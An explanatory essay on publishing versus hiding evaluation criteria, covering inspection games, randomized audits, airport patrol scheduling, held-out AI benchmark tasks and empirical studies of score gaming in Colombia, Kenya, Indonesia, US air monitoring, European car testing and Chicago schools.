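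Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument assumes that the teacher knows how many marks an hour of cheating yields, but in a real class that number varies between students. A student who can get 5 marks an hour from either cheating or copying won't study, whatever weights the teacher sets. The teacher also needs at least two measures that respond to the same good effort. If the test were the only measure in this example, cheating would always earn more marks than studying.

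*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the features it uses. A student who has read the weights but doesn't realise that studying helps with homework could still choose to copy, so a teacher may need to explain both how the grade is calculated and how to do well.

Publishing a badly chosen feature can encourage harmful behavior. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks on a tool that American child welfare officials used to predict risk. It counted a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps and public housing, and Eubanks argued that families might avoid help they needed for fear of a high score. Hiding the feature might have prevented this, at least until families found out about it. Removing the feature would have been a more lasting remedy,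 provided the tool could work without it.

The benefits agency gains little from this argument, because it pays people for scoring low. Schools, employers and licensing bodies can gain much more, because they reward people for the qualities they hope to see.

### The claim to know the rule

Ghalme and colleagues observe that the public debate about people's right to understand automated decisions has not yet led many firms to publish their models. They offer accuracy as a better incentive. But a firm that publishes only for accuracy will stop when secrecy would make its model more accurate. The argument from accountability is meant to apply even then.

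Suppose the benefits agency finds that publishing its weights would raise its share of wrong verdicts from 5 to 6 per cent. It refuses a household because the surveyor wrote down a refrigerator that belongs to the neighbours. Only the household is likely to know whose refrigerator it was, but unless the weights are published, it can't spot the mistake or tell whether it mattered. Knowing that the agency gets 95 per cent of cases right doesn't help the household find out whether its own case is one of the other 5 per cent.

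People sometimes object to what a rule counts, even if it predicts well. The agency might find that surnames or home districts help to identify poor families. Many people would think it wrong to refuse someone a benefit because of a surname, even if using surnames could make the decisions more accurate. People outside the agency can raise that objection only if they have seen the rule.

A hidden rule also gives insiders who know how the system works an advantage over outsiders, which Kleinberg and Raghavan cite as one reason not to rely on secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation based on Prosper's social network, in which each applicant learns from the cases of people up to two links away. One woman in the simulation would have got a loan if she had left her application alone. All but one of her contacts had been refused, so she drew the wrong conclusion about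 what the lender wanted, changed her details and was turned down. When applicants had little information to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones whom a published rule would have accepted were turned down in the same way.

Publishing the rule can harm other people by making the verdicts less accurate. Among 10,000 households, one more percentage point of error means 100 more wrong verdicts, and some of those households may be poor families that lose their benefit because a better-off family hid its refrigerator. They have a claim too. But once the rule is public, they can at least check the calculation and appeal, which families misjudged under a secret rule could not do. If enough appeals succeed, the agency may recover some of the lost accuracy.

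An agency might satisfy the claim with less than full publication. It could send each refused household a letter showing its own record and points, which would be enough to expose the mistake about the refrigerator. But neighbours could combine their letters and reconstruct much of the rule, so this would only delay its disclosure. Or the agency could let an independent auditor inspect the rule in confidence. The auditor could object to the use of surnames but would not know which refrigerators the surveyors had recorded wrongly.

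The strength of the claim also depends on who is being judged and what they stand to lose. A family that loses its income has a strong claim. A bank has a weaker one, which Bowman made when she complained that banks could not meaningfully appeal their stress-test results. A company sending spam has hardly any claim to see the filter's weights, though someone whose ordinary messages keep going to spam has reason to ask why.

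## The case for publishing the rule and hiding the draw

A benefits agency can publish its whole rule and still keep secret the random draw that decides which homes an inspector will visit. The draw is a much better thing to keep secret than the rule's weights, because if someone leaks the list of homes, the agency can draw a new one the same evening and lose nothing.

Publishing the rule and hiding the draw works only if people behave honestly when they know the chance of a check but not whether one is coming. Game theorists study that situation in models called inspection games. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces these models back to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s.

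### Announcing the odds of a visit

Suppose the household with 46 points can show its refrigerator to the surveyor or hide it, and the agency can send an inspector afterwards or not. The numbers below are invented.

| | Household shows the refrigerator | Household hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency visits | Agency −1, household 0 | Agency −2, household −12 |
| Agency does not visit | Agency 0, household 0 | Agency −6, household +4 |

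A household that hides the refrigerator gains a benefit worth 4 if it isn't caught, but pays a penalty of 12 if an inspector finds out. A visit costs the agency 1, or 2 if it uncovers fraud, because of the paperwork. A benefit paid to the wrong household costs the agency 6.

If neither side announces anything, no pair of fixed choices can last. When the agency never visits, the household hides the refrigerator, which gives the agency a reason to visit. The household then stops hiding it, and the agency saves money by staying at home. In the only equilibrium, each side acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. The agency visits with probability p, where

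4(1 − p) − 12p = 0, so p = 1/4,

and the household hides the refrigerator with probability q, where

−(1 − q) − 2q = −6q, so q = 1/5.

The agency loses 1.2 per household on average.

Suppose the agency announces that it will visit one home in four and sticks to it. Hiding the refrigerator still gains the household nothing on average, and this time it complies. The agency can break the tie by visiting 26 per cent of homes, which makes hiding worse for the household on average than complying. The agency's only cost is then the visits, about 0.25 per household. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that this holds for any two-by-two game with the same pattern of preferences, as long as the inspector prefers compliance to a violation at that inspection rate. The inspected party does equally well with or without the announcement.

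The table compares the results for 1,000 households and adds a third case in which the agency also publishes the list of homes it will visit.

| What households know | Visits | Households that hide the refrigerator | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement, both sides in equilibrium | 250 | 200 | 1,200 |
| The rate, but not the list | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| The rate and the list | 250 | 750 | 4,750 |

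An agency that had to publish its list would do better to visit all 1,000 homes, at a cost of 1,000.

The idea of letting the inspector go first comes from Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966). He assumed that the inspector could announce the odds in advance, while the other player, having promised to comply, could hardly threaten openly to break the promise. This is now called *inspector leadership*. It fits ordinary experience better than the version without an announcement, in which a fifth of households cheat. According to the book chapter *Inspector Leadership*, inspected parties choose legal behaviour in the vast majority of cases.

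Households must also believe that the agency will carry out its visits. Once every household is honest, visits waste money, so an agency free to change its mind would stop making them. Von Stengel proposes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds outsiders can verify. For example, the agency could draw lots in public once all the questionnaires are in, and send out its inspectors immediately.

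An announced rate that is slightly too low is much worse than one that is slightly too high. At 24 per cent, every household in the example hides its refrigerator, and the agency's cost jumps from 0.25 to about 5 per household. At 30 per cent, the cost is only 0.30, and the agency has some protection if it has underestimated what households stand to gain. Since no real agency knows that gain exactly, it should announce a rate somewhat above the minimum it thinks is needed.

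The agency might also consider keeping the rate secret. Secrecy helps here when households guess too high, whereas in the scholarship model it helped when applicants guessed the weight too low. If households believe the agency visits half of all homes when it visits a tenth, they stay honest and the agency saves on visits. This stops working once enough neighbours have told each other whether they were visited, and the agency must then regain its credibility as well as pay for more inspectors.

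### Visits that people can count

Many inspectors have a fixed number of visits, and the people they inspect can count the visits. Von Stengel's main model covers this case. For example, an inspector will visit a factory once in the next four quarters. The factory gains 1 each time it dumps waste unseen, and loses 3 if the inspector arrives in a quarter when it is dumping.

If the inspector can commit to the odds, the best schedule is a one-in-seven chance of a visit in the first quarter. If no visit has taken place, the chance rises to one in six in the second quarter, one in five in the third, and certainty in the fourth. The factory obeys the law until the inspector has come, then dumps waste in every remaining quarter, an average of 6/7 times a year. The fixed budget reveals part of the draw, because a factory that has been inspected knows it is safe until the new year.

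Von Stengel suggests, as an extension, replacing the fixed number of visits with an overall frequency and a public randomising device. In this example, the inspector could hold a new draw each quarter, with a one-in-four chance of a visit. The average is still one visit a year. The factory never knows it is safe, so it never gains by dumping. The inspector needs a budget flexible enough for the occasional year with three or four visits.

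### When to announce exactly what will be tested

An inspection game punishes people for what they do wrong, but schools mostly want pupils to do more of something, and some pupils find it harder than others. The economist Edward Lazear treated the two problems together in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). He used drivers and speed traps as a model for exams and asked whether a school should announce exactly what its test will cover. His answer depends on how hard pupils find learning. If they find it hard, the school should concentrate their incentives by telling them what the test requires.

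Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the exam has room for 20. Each topic a pupil knows that comes up is worth 10 units of effort to them. Learning a topic takes an able pupil 1 unit and a struggling pupil 4.

If the school hides which 20 of the 100 topics it has drawn, each topic has a one-in-five chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 2 on average. That outweighs the effort for the able pupil, who therefore learns all 100. Announcing the 20 topics would be a mistake in this case, because the pupil would learn only those.

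The struggling pupil faces the same average reward of 2 per topic, but learning one takes an effort of 4, so the pupil learns nothing. If the school teaches to the test by announcing its 20 topics, the reward for each rises to 10, and the pupil learns all of them.

The school can also choose something in between, by publishing a longer list from which it will draw the 20 topics.

| What the school announces | Average value of learning a listed topic | Topics the able pupil learns | Topics the struggling pupil learns |
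|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 topics in the exam | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 topics, of which 20 will come up | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the syllabus of 100 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

With these numbers, the list of 40 is better than the list of 20 for both pupils. Whether it is also better than the bare syllabus depends on how many pupils in the class are able. If half are able, the syllabus produces an average of 50 topics per pupil and the list of 40 produces 40. If a quarter are able, the syllabus produces 25. A school that worries most about its weakest pupils might prefer the list even in the first class, because half the pupils there give up under the syllabus.

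All of this applies to lists of topics, not to the exam questions themselves, as Texarkana showed.

The same arithmetic applies to speeding. Say the police have 10 patrol cars for 100 stretches of road, and a driver gains 5 by speeding on one stretch. If the police place the cars at random and the fine is 100, a driver who speeds pays an average of 10 per stretch, so nobody speeds. If the fine is 20, the average falls to 2 and everybody speeds. If the police keep the fine at 20 but announce where the cars are, drivers slow down on those 10 stretches. If they instead announce only that all 10 cars are somewhere on 30 named stretches, the average fine there rises to 6.7 and drivers slow down on all 30.

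Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) reach a similar conclusion about policing over time in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*. They show that intermittent crackdowns, or periods of unusually heavy enforcement, can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime, and not just a response to public pressure. Some people offend between crackdowns, but spreading the same officers evenly might deter nobody.

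### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. They did not have enough officers to cover everything all the time. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that this is dangerous because an adversary can watch the patrols, notice patterns and exploit them.

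ARMOR treats the problem as a game in which the police first commit to a set of probabilities, and an attacker who has observed them then picks a target. A simple example shows why tossing a coin is not enough. Suppose one dog team has to guard two terminals. An attacker gains 3 by attacking the larger terminal and 1 by attacking the smaller, but nothing if the dogs are there. If the team always guards the larger terminal, the attacker is sure to gain 1 at the smaller. If it divides its time equally, the attacker can gain an average of 1.5 at the larger. The team's best strategy is to guard the larger terminal three-quarters of the time, chosen at random, which limits the attacker to an average gain of 0.75 at either terminal.

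An attacker who watches for months can learn the three-quarters probability but still won't know where the dogs will be tomorrow. The police don't have to publish the probabilities, as long as they choose them on the assumption that the attacker knows them. Shannon likewise assumed that an enemy knows how a cipher works.

The real problem has many more locations, and the police can't be sure what an attacker wants. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that allows for several possible types of attacker, and an interface that lets officers occasionally adjust or override the schedule to suit local conditions. Some overrides are unavoidable, but if officers always moved the early checkpoint to the most convenient road, they would bring back the pattern that the program had removed.

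By January 2009, officers had inspected more than 285,000 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. That is good evidence that the police found the program usable, but little evidence about whether it deterred attacks, because attacks on airports are too rare to tell whether any were prevented.

### Held-out tests

AI evaluators use the same design when they publish sample tasks and score models on others. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, releases practice tasks and explains how it marks answers, but bases its verified scores on tasks it has kept back. A developer can see what kind of puzzle to expect and check its own system, but can't train the system on the answers that will count.

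Testing a model on hidden tasks resembles Lazear's exam more than the inspection game, because nobody fines a developer for a low score. If the hidden tasks are a fair sample of a class of tasks, the developer can improve its chances of a high score only by making the model better at the whole class.

Publishing part of the pool also lets the evaluator detect gaming. If the public and hidden tasks are equally hard, a model that has learned the general skill should do about equally well on both. A model that scores 80 per cent on the public tasks and 55 per cent on the hidden ones has probably learned something specific to the public set. The comparison needs enough tasks to be informative. A model that can solve 60 per cent of a large pool will typically score about five points above or below that on a random sample of 100, so a five-point gap is weak evidence of gaming.

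### What a hidden draw cannot do without

Announced odds deter only people who expect to pay when caught. In the household's case, where honesty always brings zero, the lowest inspection rate that deters is

gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + penalty).

With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 12, the required inspection rate is 25 per cent. If appeals and unpaid fines reduce the average penalty to 4, the agency has to visit half of all homes. If a household caught hiding its refrigerator is only denied the benefit, the penalty is zero and the agency has to visit every home. Raising the penalty to 36 would lower the rate to 10 per cent, but a family wrongly blamed for its neighbours' refrigerator would then face the larger penalty. *Inspector Leadership* points out that avoiding false alarms is in the interest of both sides.

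Every case also needs a real chance of selection. If an agency visits a quarter of all homes but never those up a bad mountain road, the families there will soon work out that their chance is zero. A regulator reveals the draw outright if it publishes the days on which its air-pollution monitors will run. Examiners make an equivalent mistake if they promise questions from the whole syllabus but set them from the same third of it every year.

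The pool has to be large, because using a task exposes it to some extent. Suppose 100 tasks in the pool have leaked and a developer's model has memorised them, but it can solve only 40 per cent of the rest. The model would score about 46 per cent on a test drawn from a pool of 1,000 tasks, and about 70 per cent if the pool held only 200.

Hiding the draw, even perfectly, doesn't fix a badly chosen rule. If a family has really sold its refrigerator to stay under 40 points, or turned down a formal job, an unannounced inspector will find every answer on the questionnaire to be true. Likewise, if one shortcut solves most of the tasks in a pool, a developer can discover it from the public samples and it will work on the hidden ones too. Surprise visits only catch people who behave differently when they expect a check. To address people who have rearranged their lives to suit the criterion, the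 evaluator has to revisit the choice of features and weights.

### Drawing the rule itself by lot

An evaluator that publishes one rule and hides which cases it will check could go further and pick the rule at random too. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, compare two ways of doing this. In both, the evaluator announces the odds of using each rule. It then either draws the rule after applicants have adjusted their profiles, or draws it and shows it to them before they adjust. They find that the second is better for the evaluator.

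Here is one of their examples with a story added. A board that licenses mountain guides has ten possible rules, each of which accepts one of ten certificates. Qualified applicants have no certificate yet but have time to earn any one of the ten. Unqualified applicants already have a certificate, and all they can do is leave it off the form. An opponent of the board, who knows the odds but not the result of the draw, decides who applies next.

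Suppose the board gives each of the ten rules an equal chance and hides the draw. A qualified applicant has to guess which certificate to submit and fails nine times in ten. Changing the odds doesn't help much. If the board accepts some certificate, or a form without one, at least half the time, the opponent sends an unqualified person who can apply that way. If it accepts nothing that often, the opponent sends a qualified person, who fails more than half the time. Either way, the board misjudges at least half of these applicants, or at least 500 out of 1,000, when the best of the ten rules would have misjudged no more than 100.

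If the board draws a rule at one-in-ten odds and shows it to the applicant, a qualified applicant earns the right certificate and always passes. An unqualified applicant passes only if the rule favours the certificate he already has, which happens one time in ten. The board can therefore expect at most 100 mistakes in 1,000.

More generally, Ahmadi and colleagues count the evaluator's extra mistakes compared with the best single rule in hindsight. When applicants respond before the draw, the worst-case number grows in proportion to the number of applicants. When they see the result first, the evaluator can keep it down to roughly

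T^(2/3) × (ln N)^(1/3)

for T applicants and N rules, leaving out a constant, if the opponent fixes the order of applicants in advance. With ten rules and a million applicants, that is about 13,000 extra mistakes, or 1.3 per cent. Their method includes accepting everybody at a few randomly chosen moments. An applicant who is sure to pass has no reason to alter anything, so the evaluator sees some true profiles and can work out how each rule would have treated them.

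This reverses the usual advice for making predictions against an adversary, which is to hide one's random choices for as long as possible. That advice assumes there is only one other party, who wants the evaluator to fail. Ahmadi and colleagues consider three parties: the board, an opponent who chooses the applicants, and the applicants themselves. The opponent is hostile, so the board does need to hide the draw from him. The applicants only want to pass, and the board also wants the qualified ones to pass. Hiding the draw from applicants deprives them of the information they need to show that they qualify.

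The inspection game has a different result because a household that knows no inspector is coming can use that knowledge only to cheat, while a guide who knows which certificate counts can use it to comply. The hospital manager in Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model could hedge against a hidden formula by working on both tasks, but a guide has time for only one certificate.

The result describes a worst case in which an adversary chooses the applicants, a situation few licensing boards face. Ahmadi and colleagues also cite Braverman and Garg (2020), who found that when applicants differ in only one feature, a rule that accepts people with announced probabilities can be more accurate than a fixed rule. Still, an evaluator that wants to add some unpredictability to a published criterion has a reason to randomize which cases it checks, and to tell people which rule will apply to them before they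 prepare.

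## Does disclosure cause gaming, and how much?

Whether an evaluator should hide its criterion, publish it, or publish it and hide the draw depends on how much gaming results from disclosure, how long a secret criterion stays secret, whether publishing a criterion leads evaluators to fix it, and what changes when the subjects are AI models.

Economists can't predict from theory how much gaming to expect, because it depends on how hard it is for people to change their scores. They have tried to measure it in several countries, with results ranging from no detectable change in what people buy to millions of altered records. In most of these studies, either something else changed along with disclosure or disclosure didn't change at all.

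### When local officials received the formula

The example of the benefits agency and refrigerators is a simplified version of a scheme that Colombia began in 1994. The government scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on their housing, utilities, schooling, income and household make-up. An urban family with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the score, but each municipality ran its own interviews and typed in the answers.

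Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency presented the formula to municipal administrators and gave them a pamphlet of it. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. If nobody games such a score, about as many families should land just below the cut-off as just above it. They found no clear difference in the early years. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until the scheme ended in 2003.

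Colombia's 1999 recession doesn't explain the jump at the cut-off of 47. It could have made more families poor, but it wouldn't have pushed them to one side of a particular number. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had no benefit to gain, and found no jump in any of them. The formula itself doesn't produce extra scores just below 47 either. They counted about 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and the resulting distribution of scores was smooth at the cut-off.

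Several groups could have done the gaming. There were stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed one another's children for the interview. But families had not received the formula, so a household that hid a television could not easily know whether it would score 47 points or 52.

The interview records suggest that officials manipulated the scores. In one municipality, staff recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had the same score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified places and months in which unusually many families had almost exactly the same answers as another family interviewed there that month. These matching families included about 415,000 people. Of these people, 91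 per cent were interviewed after 1997, and 97 per cent scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the respondents in the 1993 survey.

Mayors had a motive, because voters wanted the insurance. A mayor could not serve two terms in a row, but had a party to help and perhaps a later career. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been closer, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of competitiveness. Camacho and Conover found no such relationship at other times.

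They estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of roughly 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The near-identical answers account for only about a seventh of the three million, so it is less certain who changed the rest. Some of the people whose scores fell may also have been poor and misjudged by the formula, in which case the change did some good.

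The timing is strong evidence that the pamphlet mattered, but every municipality could get it at about the same time, so there is no group without the formula to compare with. Voters' understanding of the program was also changing. At first many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and mayors held more interviews before elections. As people learned that they needed a low score, low scores became more valuable for politicians to hand out. Some of the jump may therefore come from voters learning that the score mattered, rather than from officials learning how to calculate it. Even without the pamphlet, officials could probably have used the scoring program to find a passing set of answers by trial and error, though this would have taken longer.

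Colombia is also a poor test of the kind of publication its supporters have in mind, because the government gave the formula to the people who filled in the forms, which didn't help families check their own scores. Outside scrutiny may have restrained the officials a little. The jump before elections was smaller in municipalities with more newspaper readers or more community organisations, though only by 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, and Camacho and Conover describe this evidence as suggestive.

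High schools in New York had a similar problem with pass marks that had never been secret. Teachers marked their own pupils' exit exams, and *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) estimates that they inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the pass marks. The practice disappeared after reforms stopped schools from re-marking borderline papers and then from marking their own pupils' exams, even though the pass marks stayed public. When the people who do the scoring are also gaming the measure, giving the scoring to someone else may work better than hiding the rule.

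### The same reward, with and without the rule

To measure the effect of disclosure itself, a researcher has to offer people the same reward under the same rule and show the rule to only some of them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this for *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) in Kenya, where lenders commonly use data from a person's phone to decide how much to lend. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use, including calls, texts and battery level.

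In some weeks participants had no incentive to change their behaviour. In others the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to estimate how easily people could change each behaviour. In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) if it classified them, based on their phone use, as high earners, for example. Some participants saw only that offer, while others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

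The researchers used two kinds of formula. They fitted the ordinary kind to data from the weeks without incentives. The *manipulation-robust* kind accounted for how easy they estimated each behavior was to fake, much as the scholarship foundation did when it chose its committed weight. To predict income, the ordinary formula added about 0.6 shillings for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.4 for each text sent, and added a little for each text received. The robust formula kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts sent to about 0.1. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to fake.

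The table gives the results for all eight characteristics the app tried to guess. The error is the typical difference, in dollars, between what a person received and what they should have received given their true characteristic.

| Formula | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the root mean squared error of the ordinary formula by 23 per cent, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. When both formulas were public, the robust one had an error 11 per cent lower. If an evaluator switched from hiding an ordinary formula to publishing a robust one, its error would rise from 3.78 to 4.13, an increase of 9.3 per cent with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Björkegren and colleagues treat this increase as the accuracy lost to transparency. Measured by mean squared error,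 which the scholarship foundation used, the 23 and 9.3 per cent increases become about 51 and 19 per cent.

In this experiment, hiding the ordinary formula reduced its error by 86 cents, whereas in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations of borrowers, hiding the rule mostly made it perform worse. Part of the reason is that the Kenyan participants were bad at guessing what the formula rewarded. When they couldn't see it, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with about 75 per cent when they could. The wrong guesses did little harm, since the hidden formula's error was only about 3 per cent higher than in weeks without incentives.

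The 23 per cent is an average over very different targets, so it is hard to judge how far it applies elsewhere. For income alone, disclosure raised the ordinary formula's error by less than 4 per cent, from 3.55 to 3.68. Both figures come from groups of fewer than a hundred observations, so the true effect could be larger or smaller, and the robust formula's advantage for income was not statistically significant. Another target was the number of texts a person had sent in an earlier week. A formula that predicts texting will probably have to reward texting, which is the easiest thing to fake on a phone.

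The formulas were also weak before any gaming. A person's phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so even without gaming, the income formula's error can have been at most about 1 per cent smaller than if everybody had received the same payment. A little gaming can make such a weak criterion worthless. If a formula explained half of the variation, gaming could add the same number of cents to its error and the formula would still be useful.

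People gamed the ordinary formula less effectively than the researchers' model predicted. Based on estimates of how easily people could change each behaviour, the model predicted that the formula's error would reach 7.78 once disclosed, but the actual error was 4.64. For the robust formula, the model predicted 4.02 and the actual figure was 4.13. Unlike simulated subjects, real people may be too busy or too uninterested to make every profitable change.

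However, few evaluators disclose a rule as helpfully as the app in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026). Each formula used at most three behaviours. Focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app rounded the numbers and offered, say, 5 shillings for every 10 calls (online appendix). When a bank regulator publishes several hundred equations, the rule is harder to understand, although banks can hire people to study it.

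According to the appendix, participants had to opt in each week before they saw that week's offer, so the formula could not have affected who joined. They also had to upload their data at the end of the week, and the analysis leaves out those who did not. If people who saw a formula and did badly were less likely to upload their data, the groups would no longer be quite comparable.

The estimates changed as the researchers revised their analysis. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the 2020 version of the study, put the loss at 23 per cent for the ordinary formula and about 8 per cent for the robust one. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2018, revised July 2023) put the losses at 17 and 6 per cent. The robust formula lost less every time, but the differences between versions are about as large as the standard errors, so the exact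 percentages don't deserve much weight.

### Cheap answers and expensive purchases

A poverty score can misdirect some benefits, and it does further harm if people give up useful things to look poor. England and Scotland once taxed houses by their windows, and people boarded the windows up. Poverty scores tax possessions in much the same way. In Indonesia, a household that fully understood the incentives would have faced an implicit tax of about 15 per cent on its consumption.

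Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether Indonesians behaved as if they faced such a tax. In 2015 the government interviewed 25 million households to decide who was eligible for benefits. At the researchers' request, it randomly assigned each of the country's 34 provinces a questionnaire that asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and about either active SIM cards or the type of toilet. The government explained in local meetings that the interviews would help decide who got benefits, but it kept the formula secret.

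About six months later, a separate national survey asked over 250,000 households what they owned. In provinces where the benefits questionnaire had mentioned televisions, households were 15 per cent less likely to report having one. The survey had no connection with benefits, but people seem to have been careful in case it did. A year later, the difference had gone. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

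Retailers' sales figures showed no fall in television purchases in those provinces. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96 per cent of the drop in reported televisions came from changes in reporting rather than in ownership. Phone companies' records showed no drop in SIM cards either, though that estimate is less precise.

The contrast makes sense because hiding a television is much easier than living without one. A family can deny having a television, or cover it with a cloth when the interviewer arrives. Going without one means giving it up every day to change one answer among dozens, in an interview held every three or four years and scored by a formula nobody has seen. In Kenya, too, people mostly changed whatever was easy to change. Offering a cent for each text sent raised the number of texts about 49 times as much as offering a cent for each person called during working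 hours raised the number of people called, although both estimates are rough.

The Indonesian study is good evidence against the fear that poverty scores make people poorer, but it covers only one level of disclosure, in which households knew the questions and had to guess the weights. They guessed wrong, since the government used none of the four extra questions in its final formula. If it had announced that a television added 10 points to a family's score and that the limit was 40, some families near the limit might have sold theirs. The researchers also did not observe what people would say about televisions at the next benefits interview, where they would have much more reason to lie.

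The study also tested the effect of adding only one question. When an agency already asks about thirty-odd things, one more question adds little to the incentive to game the answers. Households that had learned to underreport everything would look the same in every province, so a comparison between provinces would miss them.

### A published calendar

Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors of particle pollution run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare the air near these monitors on days when they ran and days when they did not. The six-day cycle shifts through the days of the week, so commuting should not follow it, and neither should the weather.

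Pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on the monitored days. The difference was greatest when pollution was high and a city was at risk of exceeding the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments as well as factories helped arrange the reductions.

On average, this distortion is small. If one day in six is 1.6 per cent cleaner than the rest, the monitor's reading is about 1.3 per cent below the true average. That could still change whether a city close to the limit passes. Satellites measure particles in the whole column of air, so the effect at ground level, where people breathe, might be different.

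Zou's comparison shows that someone used the calendar, but not how clean the air would be if the agency hid it. Suppose polluters cut back in proportion to the incentive, as the scholarship applicants did with their coaching. With a hidden calendar, each day has a one-in-six chance of monitoring, so polluters would cut back each day by a sixth of what they now cut on the monitored day. The total reduction over six days would be the same, so hiding the calendar wouldn't make the air cleaner, but the monitor would give an accurate reading. If cutting back for a day involves a fixed cost, such as shutting down a furnace, the air could get dirtier, because polluters might not think a one-in-six chance of monitoring is worth responding to.

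### Higher stakes under a rule everyone knew

Some of the best-known examples of gaming involve no new disclosure. European carmakers used to measure fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions on a standard laboratory driving cycle, whose speeds and timings were public. In the 2000s, several governments tied car taxes to the official carbon dioxide figure, and in 2009 the European Union set a binding target for the average emissions of each maker's new cars. These policies made a good result worth much more, although the test was no more public than before.

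Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel-consumption figures with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought. The gap grew sharply over this period. Cars that improved in the laboratory but not on the road are what one would expect if makers were preparing them for the test. More aggressive driving or worse traffic is a less likely explanation, because either would affect old and new models alike.

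Reynaert and Sallee also asked who gained from the gaming. Preparing a car for a test is cheaper than building one that uses less fuel, and makers passed some of the saving on to buyers in lower prices. But buyers who believed the official figure spent more on fuel than they expected. In the paper's simulations, even misled buyers came out ahead over a wide range of assumptions, because the benefit of lower prices outweighed the harm from the misleading information. The extra carbon dioxide harmed everyone affected by it.

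Schools offer another comparison because pupils often take two tests of the same subject, only one of which has consequences. In 1996 the Chicago school district began holding back pupils who scored too low on a standard reading and mathematics test, and putting schools with poor results on probation. Teachers already knew the test well because the district had been giving it for years. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that scores rose sharply after the change, relative to both earlier trends in Chicago and other large Midwestern cities.

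Illinois also gave its own low-stakes test, and younger pupils in Chicago did no better on it than they would have without the policy. Jacob examined individual questions and concluded that the gains on the district's test came from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder. Teachers also moved more pupils into special education and spent less time on science and social studies, where scores had no consequences.

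A gap between two tests doesn't prove that the higher result is false. The tests cover somewhat different material, and pupils may not try on one that doesn't count. Learning to concentrate for a whole exam could also be a real gain. But if pupils had become much better at reading in general, their scores on the state's test should have risen somewhat too.

### Separating disclosure from stakes

The table puts the six cases side by side. "Records" means who could alter the data or what went into it.

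| Case | What people knew | Cost of faking | Records | What they stood to gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Officials knew the weights and cut-off | Very low for a clerk | Municipal staff | Insurance for families, votes for mayors | About 3 million people's scores changed |
| Kenya | The formula, shown to some participants | Low for texts, higher for calls | The participants | Up to 10 dollars a week | Error up 23%, or 9% after switching to a robust rule |
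| Indonesia | The questions | Nothing to deny a television, a lot to give one up | Households | Possible future benefits | Reports down 15%, sales unchanged |
| United States | The calendar | Moderate, for one day in six | Polluters and cities | Avoiding costly federal rules | Pollution 1.6% lower on monitored days |
| Europe | The whole test procedure | Low compared with a better engine | Carmakers | Lower taxes, meeting the target | Gap between test and road grew sharply |
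| Chicago | The kind of test | Teaching time | Teachers | Promotion for pupils, no probation for schools | Gains on the district's test, none for younger pupils on the state's |

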